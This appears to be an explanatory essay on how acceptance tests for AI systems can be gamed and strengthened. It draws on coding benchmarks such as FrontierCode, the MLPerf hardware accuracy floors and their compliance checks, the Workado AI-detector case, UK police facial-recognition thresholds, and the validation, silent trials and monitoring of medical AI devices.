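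METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected an acceptable change. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which examined unusually difficult tasks and checked whether the tests could reject a correct fix. METR checked whether the fixes that models had actually written were acceptable, and a test that can reject correct fixes may still reject mostly bad ones.

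FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, is meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept a code change. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the developers listed the faults that would make them refuse a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero. Any other change is scored against the full list of criteria, which also includes things such as style.

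Several of the checks address weaknesses of earlier benchmarks. A language model adapts the tests to the names used in the submitted code, so a correct fix doesn't fail just because it names a function differently. The benchmark also runs the model's own tests on the original, broken code. They have to fail there, because a test that passes on the broken code can't detect the bug. Before a task is used, its author tries to write a bad solution that passes and a good one that fails.

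Automatic tests and a language model, rather than the maintainers themselves, apply the maintainers' criteria to each submission, so the score is a prediction of what a maintainer would decide. The criteria can be strict. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a warning message that would have looked right on the screen, but sent only the first line through the new function it had been asked to create. Under the maintainer's rules, that was a reason to refuse the change, because a later edit to the function would affect only part of the message.

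Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, released on October 27, with tasks from 55% more projects and 43% more grounds for refusal. Some of these test whether a model fixes every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. The best model at launch was Claude Opus 5.5:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
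| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

With an acceptance threshold of 45%, all five models would pass on the older version, but only one would pass on the newer. At a score of 45.5%, the share of changes without a disqualifying fault must be at least 45.5%. It can be higher because an acceptable change can still lose points for style, so the score isn't the percentage of changes that maintainers would accept.

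Cognition keeps the tasks in its FrontierCode benchmark private to limit contamination, but they come from public projects, so models may have seen related code. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the project's own fix, so memorising that fix should be less useful. Keeping the tasks private also makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI, a research group that reviews benchmarks, labels the earlier version of FrontierCode "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1* and labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

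Cognition also trains its own programming models, including SWE-1.6, so it competes on a test it controls. SWE-2, apparently the successor to SWE-1.6, came third of eight on the older version of the test and sixth on the newer one. This is mildly reassuring about the newer version, since a company that wanted to flatter its own model probably wouldn't have published that result. The drop could also mean that SWE-2 was fitted too closely to the older tasks, but it doesn't prove this, because the new tasks are larger and differ in many ways.

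### Choosing the cases

A developer can raise a score by leaving out the cases the system finds hard. Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 scans, and the developer removes 100 as too blurred to read. The system is right on 828 of the other 900, or 92%, and passes a threshold of 90%. If it had been tested on all 1,000 and been right on half of the blurred scans, its accuracy would have been 87.8%, and it would have failed.

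A reader who knows how many cases the developer removed can work out the possible range. If the developer kept a share c of the cases and the system was right on a share a of those, then:

c × a ≤ accuracy on all cases ≤ c × a + (1 − c)

Overall accuracy could be anywhere from 82.8% to 92.8%, depending on how the system does on the excluded cases, so the published 92% doesn't show whether it meets the threshold. The range widens quickly as the developer excludes more cases. If the developer keeps only 70% of the cases, a perfect score on them is compatible with an overall accuracy as low as 70%.

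Leaving cases out of the test can be legitimate when the product also refuses them in use and someone else examines those patients. But the test then needs to set a minimum share of cases that the system must answer. Otherwise a developer can make the system refuse more cases until the rest are easy enough for it to pass. The retinal software in the German hospital described earlier gave a diagnosis for only 63.4% of patients, and an accuracy figure calculated on those patients alone would have hidden that.

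Testing on only a narrow kind of case can have the same effect, even if nobody removes anything. Workado sold a program that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, Workado claimed over 98% accuracy "across all types of text" from AI programs such as ChatGPT. The FTC, the American agency that acts against deceptive advertising, alleged that independent testing found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose content.

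The training data explains this. Workado advertised that the model had learned from blog posts and Wikipedia entries, among other material, but according to the complaint, quoted by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, it had learned from abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado had neither built nor trained the model, and hadn't tested whether it would be equally accurate on marketing copy and the other everyday writing that its customers usually submitted. The model may well have been very accurate on academic abstracts. This was an extreme case of distribution shift, because Workado advertised accuracy on kinds of writing that its evidence didn't cover.

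The FTC describes the 53% as accuracy, but Truth in Advertising describes it as sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts that the program caught. If the program correctly identified 98% of human-written texts and 53% of AI-written ones, its accuracy on an equal mix would be about 76%. That would be far below 98%, but clearly better than a coin toss.

A customer could have discovered the problem by testing the program on 20 samples of known authorship, which are easy to make by writing half and asking a chatbot for the rest. If the program was right 53% of the time on the customer's kind of text, it would have got 18 or more samples right in only about one in 2,000 such tests.

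Workado settled, so these remain allegations. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates the final order to August 28, 2025. According to the FTC, the order forbids the company from advertising its detectors' accuracy without competent and reliable evidence for the claim. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so Workado could still sell a detector that is right 53% of the time, as long as it doesn't claim more.

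### Moving the criterion

A developer whose system has failed can look for a measure on which it passed. In METR's review, maintainers approved 68% of the changes written by human programmers. If they approve 34% of a model's changes, its score is 34%, or 50% if that figure is divided by the human rate. Either score is defensible, and METR published results both ways. With an acceptance threshold of 45%, a developer who chose between them after seeing the result could turn a fail into a pass.

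The decision threshold is just as easy to move, and a system's users may have their own reasons for moving it. British police use facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. The software scores each comparison and returns the photograph as a potential match if the score is high enough. The cut-off, which police call the match threshold, is a decision threshold rather than an acceptance threshold.

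Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 of bias in the software. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, had shown that it was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced these differences. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the month after making it.

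Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a police inspectorate's report from November 2026, gives a slightly different timeline, in which the council told chief constables about the stricter setting in November 2024 and lowered it again later that month. In both accounts, the stricter setting lasted only a short time.

The number of leads is a poor measure of accuracy, because a wrong match counts as much as a right one. Software that returned a photograph for every search would score 100%. But the police complaint may still have had merit. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the laboratory's false positive rates as 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. These are the shares of searches that return someone even though the person pictured isn't in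 the database. At such rates, wrong matches would explain only a few of the 42 potential matches per 100 searches that disappeared, so most of the lost leads would have been correct.

That calculation assumes the software errs about as often in police work as it did in the laboratory. This is uncertain, because security camera pictures can be much worse than test images and the settings may have differed. Better police records would settle the question, but the inspectors found that forces generally couldn't show that facial recognition had improved their results, and that many lacked the information to judge how well they were using it. So when the council weighed the leads against the harm of wrong matches, it knew how many leads there were but apparently had no good count of the correct ones. The inspectors also couldn't establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

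An acceptance threshold would have made that choice explicit. If the rule had required a false positive rate below 1% for every ethnic group, the software would have failed at the setting used for Quinn's figures, by a wide margin for two of the three groups. Police could then have argued for a looser limit, but they would have had to say how many wrong matches they would accept and for which groups.

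The British government's *Summary* (2025) of the tests emphasises a different number, reporting that at the setting police use, the software returned a match in over 99% of searches when the right person was in the database. It adds that some groups were more likely to appear wrongly in the results "in a limited set of circumstances", but doesn't give the rates. The 99% is a sensitivity, and lowering the match threshold can't reduce it, so it can't show whether the threshold is too low. The summary also says that a trained operator and an investigator have to check every potential match, but the inspectors found that investigators didn't always look for supporting evidence before acting.

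The government has chosen replacement software from Idemia. Police should be able to use it in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The official summary states that the software "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", but that finding covers only the settings tested. If police forces again ask for more leads and someone lowers the match threshold, the software will need retesting at the new setting.

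## The accuracy floor in the MLPerf hardware benchmark

Computer makers can also trade accuracy for speed, which sells better. MLPerf Inference, a hardware benchmark, compares how fast different computers run the same trained models. The industry group MLCommons publishes new results about every six months. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* page, the working group's two chairs are from AMD and Dell, which both enter or sell the kind of hardware it tests. A computer can look faster by using less precise arithmetic, so every entry in the main competition must keep the model's accuracy above a set floor.

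The usual way to save time is quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits than the standard 32. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, and a 4-bit number only 16. If a model's weights lie between −1 and 1, the available values are about 0.008 apart with 8 bits and about 0.13 apart with 4, and the computer rounds each weight to one of them. Shorter numbers take up less memory and are faster to move and multiply, but the rounding changes some of the model's answers.

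### How the organisers set the first floor

*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version of the benchmark, which had two divisions. In the closed division, everyone ran equivalent versions of the same models on the same data. In the open division, entrants could change the model and set their own accuracy targets. Nearly every closed-division entry had to reach 99% of the reference model's score with 32-bit numbers. The image classifier ResNet-50 scored 76.46% on ImageNet, so its floor was 75.70%.

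On ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the 99% rule allows about 380 more errors than the roughly 11,800 that the reference model makes, an increase of 3%. The rule would be much looser for a more accurate model. If the reference model were right 99% of the time, an entry would need to score only 98.01%, so it could make almost twice as many errors as the reference and still pass.

MLPerf compares the observed score with the floor, without a confidence bound. This is reasonable for comparing machines because each entry processes the same images as the reference model, so an unusually easy set of images would raise both scores.

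The 99% floor was based mainly on what 8-bit arithmetic could achieve. Reddi and colleagues write that 8-bit systems could reach the targets "with considerable effort", but elsewhere that an accuracy loss of about 1% was "easily achievable" without retraining. They also mention input from end users, but the floor was 99% for both photo search and machine translation, and users of the two are unlikely to have arrived at the same percentage independently.

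The organisers lowered the floor for MobileNet, a small classifier for phones, after its accuracy fell too far with 8-bit numbers in early experiments. They did this although nobody had found that phone users could tolerate more mistakes. The new floor was 98% of the reference score of 71.68%, or about 70.2%. The organisers also retrained the reference model to tolerate rounding better and supplied a ready-made 8-bit version.

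Later MLCommons submission rules offer floors of 99% and 99.9% for several tests, including those of a language model and a medical imaging model. A 99.9% floor would have allowed ResNet-50 only 38 extra errors.

### Forbidden shortcuts and how to catch them

A shared program called LoadGen sends the questions and times the answers. In accuracy mode, it runs the whole data set and records every answer. In performance mode, which produces the published speed, it normally discards the answers because recording them would slow the system down. An entrant could therefore use a less accurate calculation in performance mode than in accuracy mode.

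To prevent this, a LoadGen test records a random sample of answers during a speed run and compares them with those from the accuracy run. If a system had spoiled 5% of its answers to save time, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them 99.4% of the time. Entrants still normally measure speed and accuracy in separate runs. AMD's instructions for reproducing its 2026 results with the language model Llama 2 70B, for example, start one run for each. EEMBC, which sets the energy-measurement rules for a related benchmark for tiny devices, requires entrants to use the same firmware for accuracy, speed and energy.

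The rules also forbid caching, which means storing an answer and reusing it when the same query comes up again. Real services do this, and Reddi and colleagues mention that Google Translate doesn't translate "I love you" from scratch each time. But the benchmark would exaggerate the benefit, because its server test sends about 270,000 image queries and ImageNet has only 50,000 test images, so at least four in five queries are repeats. LoadGen checks for caching by timing one run in which every image is different and another with duplicates. If the run with duplicates is significantly faster, the system is probably caching.

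Jiang (2022), in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, suggests that the auditor also ask the company to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. A system that really runs the model should then give bad answers at about the same speed. If the answers stay good, the system isn't getting them from the model.

Entrants could also exploit the random seed, the number that determines which queries LoadGen sends and when. The official seed is fixed, so an engineer who knows it could prepare for the exact sequence, which no real service could do. LoadGen can repeat the speed test with other seeds to check whether performance drops. In the sample timetable in MLCommons' submission rules, entrants receive the seeds only a week before the deadline, which leaves less time to exploit them.

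The use of knowledge about the data set is harder to police. One of the 2019 tests used photographs that the organisers had enlarged to 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. Enlarging a picture adds pixels but no detail, so software written for these pictures could skip some of the work. The rules ban this, along with any use of statistics about the test data. Running the test with a different seed wouldn't reveal it, because the pictures would still be enlarged. Under Jiang's guidelines, the company should show that its software can also speed up other models, or the same model with layers of a different size, but this check is better at catching software fitted to the model than software fitted to the pictures.

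The draft rules from MLPerf (2019) required results to comply with the intent of the rules as well as their wording, because no list of tricks can be complete.

### What 595 cleared entries prove

The organisers cleared 595 of the more than 600 entries in the first round, but this high rate is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems. More than 400 results were in the open division, where entrants could set their own accuracy targets. Reddi and colleagues' breakdown of the closed division adds up to 166 results, so the floor applied to just over a quarter of the entries. Companies could also correct and resubmit a faulty entry, so the 595 may include some that broke a rule at first.

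Competitors review one another's entries. Under MLCommons' submission rules, each company that enters has one vote on the review committee, even on matters that affect its own results. A two-thirds majority can exclude an entry it judges deceptive. The committee may overlook a fault that changes speed by less than 2% in total if the company promises to fix it next time. Rivals have the expertise and motive to find each other's tricks, but they have less reason to object to an accuracy floor that is too low, since a lower floor makes everybody's products look faster.

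### GPT-OSS 120B in version 6.0

MLCommons (2026) released the results of version 6.0 on April 1, 2026, and called it the most significant update so far. One of the new tests uses GPT-OSS 120B, an open language model from OpenAI with 117 billion parameters. MLCommons explains in a technical post that this is the first MLPerf Inference test with different data for speed and accuracy. The speed run asks the model to summarise medical articles with little reasoning. The accuracy run gives it hard problems and tells it to reason at length:

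| Accuracy test | Subject | Attempts per problem | Accuracy target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 8 | 82.92% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 5 | 74.95% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 3 | 84.68% |

An entry must meet all three targets. The working group based them on repeated runs of OpenAI's evaluation software. The post's description of those runs names AIME25, the following year's mathematics problems. That may be a slip, but a target based on one year's problems could be too easy or too hard to meet on another's.

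The mathematics target is also less precise than its two decimal places suggest. AIME has 30 problems a year, so eight attempts at each make 240 answers, and 82.92% means 199 correct. A language model's answers to the same question can vary, and if they varied independently, a system that averages 84% over many runs would miss the target in almost three runs out of ten. The real miss rate is probably lower, because the model will get some problems right every time and others wrong every time. Companies run the test on their own machines, so a company whose system narrowly misses can try again, whether the system was unlucky or slightly too inaccurate.

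Using separate data for the two runs makes it easier for a system to be accurate only when accuracy is measured. The system could tell the runs apart by the questions, or by the instruction about how much to reason, and use less precise arithmetic for the summaries. MLCommons added two compliance tests for this benchmark.

TEST07 measures accuracy on GPQA-Diamond while the system runs in performance mode. The working group left out the mathematics and programming problems because they would have taken too much computing. The test would catch a system that lowers its precision whenever it is in performance mode, but not one that does so only for medical summaries, because nobody scores the summaries.

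TEST09 requires the average length of an entry's summaries to be within 10% of the reference average, which is about 1,250 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). The entry's average must therefore be between about 1,125 and 1,375 tokens. A system that stops early finishes each summary sooner. Writing too much can also improve a system's result, because the benchmark counts tokens per second and a longer summary spreads the work of reading a 5,000-token article over more output. The test checks only the average length, so a system could pass with half its summaries far too short and half far too long, or with 1,250-token summaries that are nonsense.

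### Speed gains that leave accuracy alone

Some gaming would not lower accuracy at all. For an interactive test with another language model, DeepSeek-R1, version 6.0 permits speculative decoding, in which a small add-on guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks the guesses together. The main model keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one, then supplies the next token itself. With three guesses, each right with probability a, the average output is:

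tokens per pass of the main model = 1 + a + a² + a³

At a = 0.7, this is 2.5 tokens per pass, and at a = 0.9 it is 3.4. An entrant who trained the add-on on the test questions could therefore gain about a third in speed, and the accuracy score would not show it because the main model still checks every guess. To prevent this, MLCommons requires all entrants to use the official add-on. They may not retrain it, reduce its precision or manipulate how many guesses the main model accepts.

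Other gains are legitimate but alter the model's calculations. GPT-OSS 120B and similar models send each token to a few of many specialised parts, called experts, and popular experts become bottlenecks. Lambda, a company that took part in version 6.0, developed software that diverts a token from a busy expert when the choice between experts was close. Lambda reports 3.9% more tokens per second with accuracy still within MLPerf's rules. Because of the accuracy floor, the organisers don't need to decide in advance whether each such change is harmless.

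### Version 6.1

Version 6.1 followed on September 16, 2026, and a record 30 organisations took part. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) describes two new tests. One times a whole chain of models that searches a collection of documents and writes an answer. The other has a programming agent work on a small local machine, and again tests accuracy and speed separately. Version 6.1 also allows speculative decoding in two interactive tests. GPT-OSS 120B remained in the benchmark, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).

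The numerical precision used in MLPerf has fallen a long way since the benchmark set its first accuracy floor. In 2019, 4-bit arithmetic was one of the novelties of the open division. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports that performance has risen 5.58-fold since version 4.0, partly because of the introduction of a 4-bit number format. A floor set for 8-bit hardware may therefore have allowed lower-precision arithmetic once engineers learned to lose less accuracy in rounding.

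### What the floor protects

The floor makes comparisons between machines fairer, but buyers still have to check that the results come from the same test. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to compare results only between compatible versions of a benchmark, and require them to state differences such as the number of chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found the version 6.0 results only partly comparable because Nvidia, AMD and Intel chose different configurations, models and scenarios.

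Meeting the floor doesn't show that a model is accurate enough for any particular use. A ResNet-50 entry can pass while getting almost a quarter of the images wrong. In the closed division, a company can't replace it with a better model, because the machines being compared must all do the same work.

The AIME problems are public, and GPT-OSS 120B may have seen some of them in training. That would be a serious objection to using the score to measure mathematical ability, but it matters much less for comparing chips, because every machine in the closed division runs the same model, with whatever it has memorised.

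A machine can pass an overall accuracy floor despite a change that matters to users. ImageNet has 1,000 categories with 50 test images each, and ResNet-50 gets about 38 of the 50 right on average. If a machine's rounding made every correct answer in nine typical categories wrong but changed nothing else, the machine would lose about 340 correct answers and still pass. It would be useless to a buyer who needed it for one of those categories.

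Reddi and colleagues write that giving up 1% of accuracy to halve the cost is sensible for finding cat photos but less so for detecting pedestrians. Suppose a hospital requires 90% accuracy, and its model scored 90.5% in 32-bit arithmetic. On a faster machine that keeps 99% of that score, the model would get 89.6%, which is below the threshold. The hospital therefore has to repeat its acceptance test on the new machine, with the same software and number format it will use for patients.

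## Acceptance procedures that are harder to game

A hospital that repeats its acceptance test on every new machine still relies on one score from one fixed set of cases. Developers can tune a system to such a test or pass it by luck, and conditions can change after the system has passed. Buyers and regulators can add other checks, but each one requires time, money or labelled cases.

### Registering the criteria

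The easiest protection is to publish the criteria before the test, so that nobody can switch to a more favorable measure after the system fails. A useful registration lists the system version, its decision threshold, the metrics, the acceptance thresholds and the number of attempts allowed. It also specifies how to count cases that get no result. For IDx-DR, that choice would have determined whether the observed sensitivity reached 85%.

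Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, recommend registering tests of medical AI the way clinical trials are registered, with the required performance set in advance. Some studies already do part of this. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, which tested eye-screening software in Liberia, used a decision threshold chosen before the study and did not change it.

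Registering a protocol takes little effort, but someone has to act when a system fails. The FDA cleared AEYE-DS for a setting in which it had missed its specificity goal, though the public protocol let outsiders see that the agency had made an exception.

### Hidden tests run by someone else

Even with registered criteria, a company can test its software on cases its developers already know. A third party can prevent this by keeping the test cases and running the software on them.

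Independent tests can give very different results from a company's own. Cleland and colleagues describe a 2021 study of seven systems for diabetic eye disease, in which sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%. The systems did worse than in their makers' own evaluations. The makers had asked the researchers not to name them, so buyers could not tell which products were much worse than the others.

Britain's National Health Service has since supported a test in which the products are named. Kingston University's *World-first platform to evaluate AI disease detection systems demonstrates safety* reports that researchers ran eight commercial systems on 1.2 million eye images from London. The systems identified between 83.7% and 98.7% of the cases needing intervention, so an acceptance threshold of 85% would have rejected at least one. They also performed consistently across ethnic groups. The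 university's summary doesn't give specificity, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the systems raised.

According to the Association of Optometrists' *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025), the researchers invited 25 companies to take part and eight accepted. A company that expects a poor result has a reason to decline, so the eight companies' results may not be typical of the other 17. Cleland and colleagues, who include the leader of the NHS study, want researchers to publish the list of invited companies. A health service could go further and buy only from companies that take part.

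The third party also has to replace some of the cases regularly, because developers can learn about even a hidden test set from its scores. Replacement also lets the third party compare results on old and new cases. Suppose a system is right on 95% of 750 old cases and 88% of 250 new ones. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the new cases may be harder, as they were in the second ImageNet test set. Harder cases are the more likely explanation if other systems also drop by about 7 points. If only this one drops, its developers may have learned the old cases.

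Developers can fairly complain that they can't check the answers in a hidden test. Ahuja and OpenAI found mistakes in answer keys and tests by inspecting individual cases, but a developer who sees only a failing score can't do that. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* offers a partial solution. The researchers analysed the results in a workspace that the software's maker could not enter, then gave the maker the data in a separate workspace to check the reported figures. This makes mistakes easier to find, but the next test needs new cases because the maker has now seen these.

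A national test also can't show how well a product works in another country. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes a comparison of four named systems on images from Tanzania and notes that such studies are still uncommon.

### Minimum scores for each group

A minimum score for each group stops a good average from hiding a bad result, but small groups often have too few cases to show whether a model meets it. In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. They report 100% sensitivity for girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, but the final test included only six kidneys from girls who needed surgery. By the exact binomial calculation used earlier, six correct answers out of six are compatible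 with a true sensitivity of 61%. The published interval has no width because it comes from resampling the same six correct answers.

Some tests limit the gap between groups instead of setting a minimum score. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a set of checks for prediction models before hospitals use them, allows a gap of 0.05 between the highest and lowest group AUROC. A model that scores 0.63 in one group and 0.60 in another would meet this limit despite being poor in both. A model that is equally good for every group can also exceed the limit by chance. If ten groups have the same true AUROC and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the highest and lowest estimates will differ by about 0.06 on average.

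RISED reports results for groups of fewer than 30 patients but doesn't count them towards the verdict. This avoids failing a model on evidence from very few patients, but it also lets a developer keep a group's poor result from counting by recruiting only 29 patients from that group. A buyer can prevent this by specifying how many people from each group the test must include.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

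In RISED, a model passes a check if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the acceptable side of the threshold, and fails if the whole interval is on the other side. If the interval includes the threshold, the verdict is inconclusive.

For example, one check measures how often a model's yes-or-no answer changes when the same patient's data are recorded slightly differently, such as with a small measurement error. By default, fewer than 5% of answers may change:

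| Patients | Number tested | Answers that changed | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health survey, 2024 | 8,978 | 3.6% | 3.3–3.9% | Pass |
| Simulated patients | 2,000 | 6.4% | 5.8–7.0% | Fail |
| Heart patients, 1989 | 61 | 7.8% | 4.1–12.3% | Inconclusive |

The third result looks worse than the second, but with only 61 patients, it could easily be due to chance. A rule that only requires the confidence bound to clear the threshold would reject both models without distinguishing a bad result from a lack of evidence. This distinction matters because the second model needs to be changed, while the third needs a larger test.

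Bellibatlu and colleagues also tried different thresholds for the simulated patients. The same model, on the same data, failed at thresholds from 2.5% to 5% and passed at 7.5% and 10%. Between 5.8% and 7.0%, the verdict would have been inconclusive. They describe the default of 5% as a starting value based on published conventions and haven't checked it against patient outcomes. The three-way rule protects a buyer from reading too much into a small sample, but somebody still has to justify the threshold.

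Another RISED check is easy to game. It moves the decision threshold from 0.5 to values between 0.1 and 0.9, and fails the model if more than 10% of patients ever get a different answer. On the simulated patients, up to 19.9% did. A developer could pass by replacing every score above 0.5 with 0.99 and every score below it with 0.01. No answers would then change, but doctors could no longer tell a borderline patient from an obvious one. RISED also checks whether the scores match the actual risk in each group, but it allows an average error of 10 points. A model that is wrong about fewer than 10% of patients in every group could therefore pass both checks with these altered scores.

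Clear verdicts can require large tests. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimate that detecting a one-point difference from the 5% threshold takes about 1,500 patients, and detecting a difference of 0.01 from the permitted AUROC gap takes at least 3,000 per group. A buyer should decide beforehand how many cases to add after an inconclusive verdict. Otherwise, the developer can keep adding cases and stop as soon as the system passes. RISED still needs a trial with hospital teams to establish whether its verdicts predict problems in use.

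### Silent trials on local data

In a silent trial, the system runs on a hospital's new patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see its answers. This can reveal problems the system has with the hospital's patients and equipment before it affects anyone's care.

Kwong and colleagues' kidney model had an AUROC of 0.90 on images held out from its original data. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys between August and December 2020, its AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The model was predicting surgery for every kidney, which raised its sensitivity from 92% to 100%. It would therefore have passed an acceptance test that set a threshold only for sensitivity.

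The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped. Most of the problem was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the model with the new data, and it scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial.

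This shows that a silent trial can catch a serious fault, though one case can't show how often that happens. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples and no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer described checking the system's answers against what clinicians found at the hospital. Without that check, a hospital can't tell whether the software's answers are right. Melissa McCradden, a researcher on the review, wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

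Hospitals also use silent trials to choose settings. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British service that used the results of its silent trial to configure the software. This is sensible, but the hospital then needs new cases for the acceptance test.

A silent trial can't measure how a system's answers affect care, because nobody acts on them. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial cannot directly show whether software reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time. A silent trial at the Thai eye clinics would have shown that the software rejected many photographs, but not how patients would respond to being sent to another clinic.

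The strongest objection to a silent trial is that some patients may go undiagnosed while it runs. Suppose a hospital sees 500 people with a disease in six months and currently detects 85% of them. If new software should detect 91%, a six-month silent trial would mean missing 30 people whom the software would have found. But if a local fault lowered the software's sensitivity to 65%, using it immediately would miss 100 more people than current practice. On these numbers, immediate use would detect more people on average unless the chance of such a fault were above about 23%.

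But a fault that large could be found in two weeks instead of six months, provided the correct diagnoses arrive quickly. In two weeks, the hospital would see about 38 people with the disease. Working software would miss three or four of them, and the faulty version about 13. That difference is large enough for a two-week trial to detect, with about two cases missed because of the trial.

Smaller faults take longer to find. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial at a London children's hospital that covered 1,052 admissions. The model predicted how long each child would stay, so the hospital's records eventually contained every correct answer. A hospital testing cancer software may have to wait much longer for the correct answers or pay specialists to label the cases.

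### Staged release

After a silent trial, a hospital can let a few clinicians use the system before everyone does. This limits the harm from failures that appear only when people act on its answers. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes six stages for software that helps doctors choose heart drugs. The developers would test it on existing records, then on records from other places and later dates, and then in a silent trial. A small group of clinicians would use it next, before a randomised trial and continued monitoring.

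Each stage has to be large enough to include the failures that matter, and someone has to recognise that the system caused them. If a system seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a first stage with 300 patients has only a 26% chance of including such a case. With 3,000 patients, the chance is 95%. About three of them would be harmed, compared with about 100 if the hospital had released the system to 100,000 patients at once.

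A developer can make the first stage look good by choosing the best-equipped hospitals with the easiest patients. Before that stage begins, the plan should therefore name the sites, include some difficult ones and set the conditions for moving to the next stage.

*AI as an intervention* points out that the later stages, especially randomised trials, can be expensive. Few products seem to get that far. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that the overwhelming majority of AI devices cleared in the United States have no linked study that tracked whether patients did better.

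### Monitoring with a withdrawal trigger

A system can also get worse after its full release, so the hospital needs a rule for when to stop using it. If the staff agree on the rule beforehand, they will find it harder to excuse a poor result once they have come to rely on the system.

Suppose software had a sensitivity of 90% when the hospital accepted it. The sample-size formula given earlier shows how many labelled cases the hospital needs to notice a fall. Here each check has an 80% chance of detecting the fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed:

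| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | People with the disease needed | Patients to label if 10% have it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 700 |
| 85% | 250 | 2,500 |
| 88% | 1,470 | 14,700 |

The hospital therefore needs about 250 people with the disease to detect a five-point fall in sensitivity. It could, for example, stop using the software if the software misses 34 or more of them. If sensitivity is still 90%, this would happen about 4% of the time. If sensitivity has fallen to 85%, it would happen about 76% of the time, slightly less than the figure from the formula because the number of misses must be a whole number.

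A hospital that sees 5,000 patients a year would take six months to collect these cases. If the fall happened at the start, the software would miss 12 or 13 extra people in that time. A clinic with 500 patients a year would need five years, which makes the check almost useless. Small clinics can pool their results, but averaging may hide a fault in one clinic's camera.

The hospital can't save much work by labelling only the patients whom the software flags, because the missed cases are among the others. Without labels, it can still monitor for changes such as a sudden rise in the number of alerts. This monitoring would have exposed the faulty kidney model on its first day, because the model was flagging everyone, but it could easily fail to detect a five-point fall in sensitivity.

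Each additional check also adds a chance of a false alarm. With the 34-miss rule, a hospital that checked every three months would have about a 57% chance of withdrawing good software within five years. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.5% per check lowers that chance to about 10%, but each check then needs about 460 people with the disease instead of 250.

The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many recommendations for feedback and withdrawal procedures but little direct evidence of how healthcare organisations monitor, change and retire their models in practice.

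### Recalls of AI medical devices

There is better evidence on products after American regulators clear them for sale, though the public record is thin. Of the public summaries for 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, only 24% included a sensitivity and 22% a specificity. Almost half didn't describe the study design. Manufacturers may have given the agency more information, but the summaries usually don't include enough for a hospital to compare a product's performance with the hospital's requirements.

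Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the share for all devices that used the FDA's most common route to market. This suggests some problems appear soon after release, when close monitoring would be most useful. But the study ended in November 2024, so any recall it counted for a device cleared that year had to be an early one. The recalled devices averaged three recalls each, and 96.6% of the 950 devices had none in their first year.

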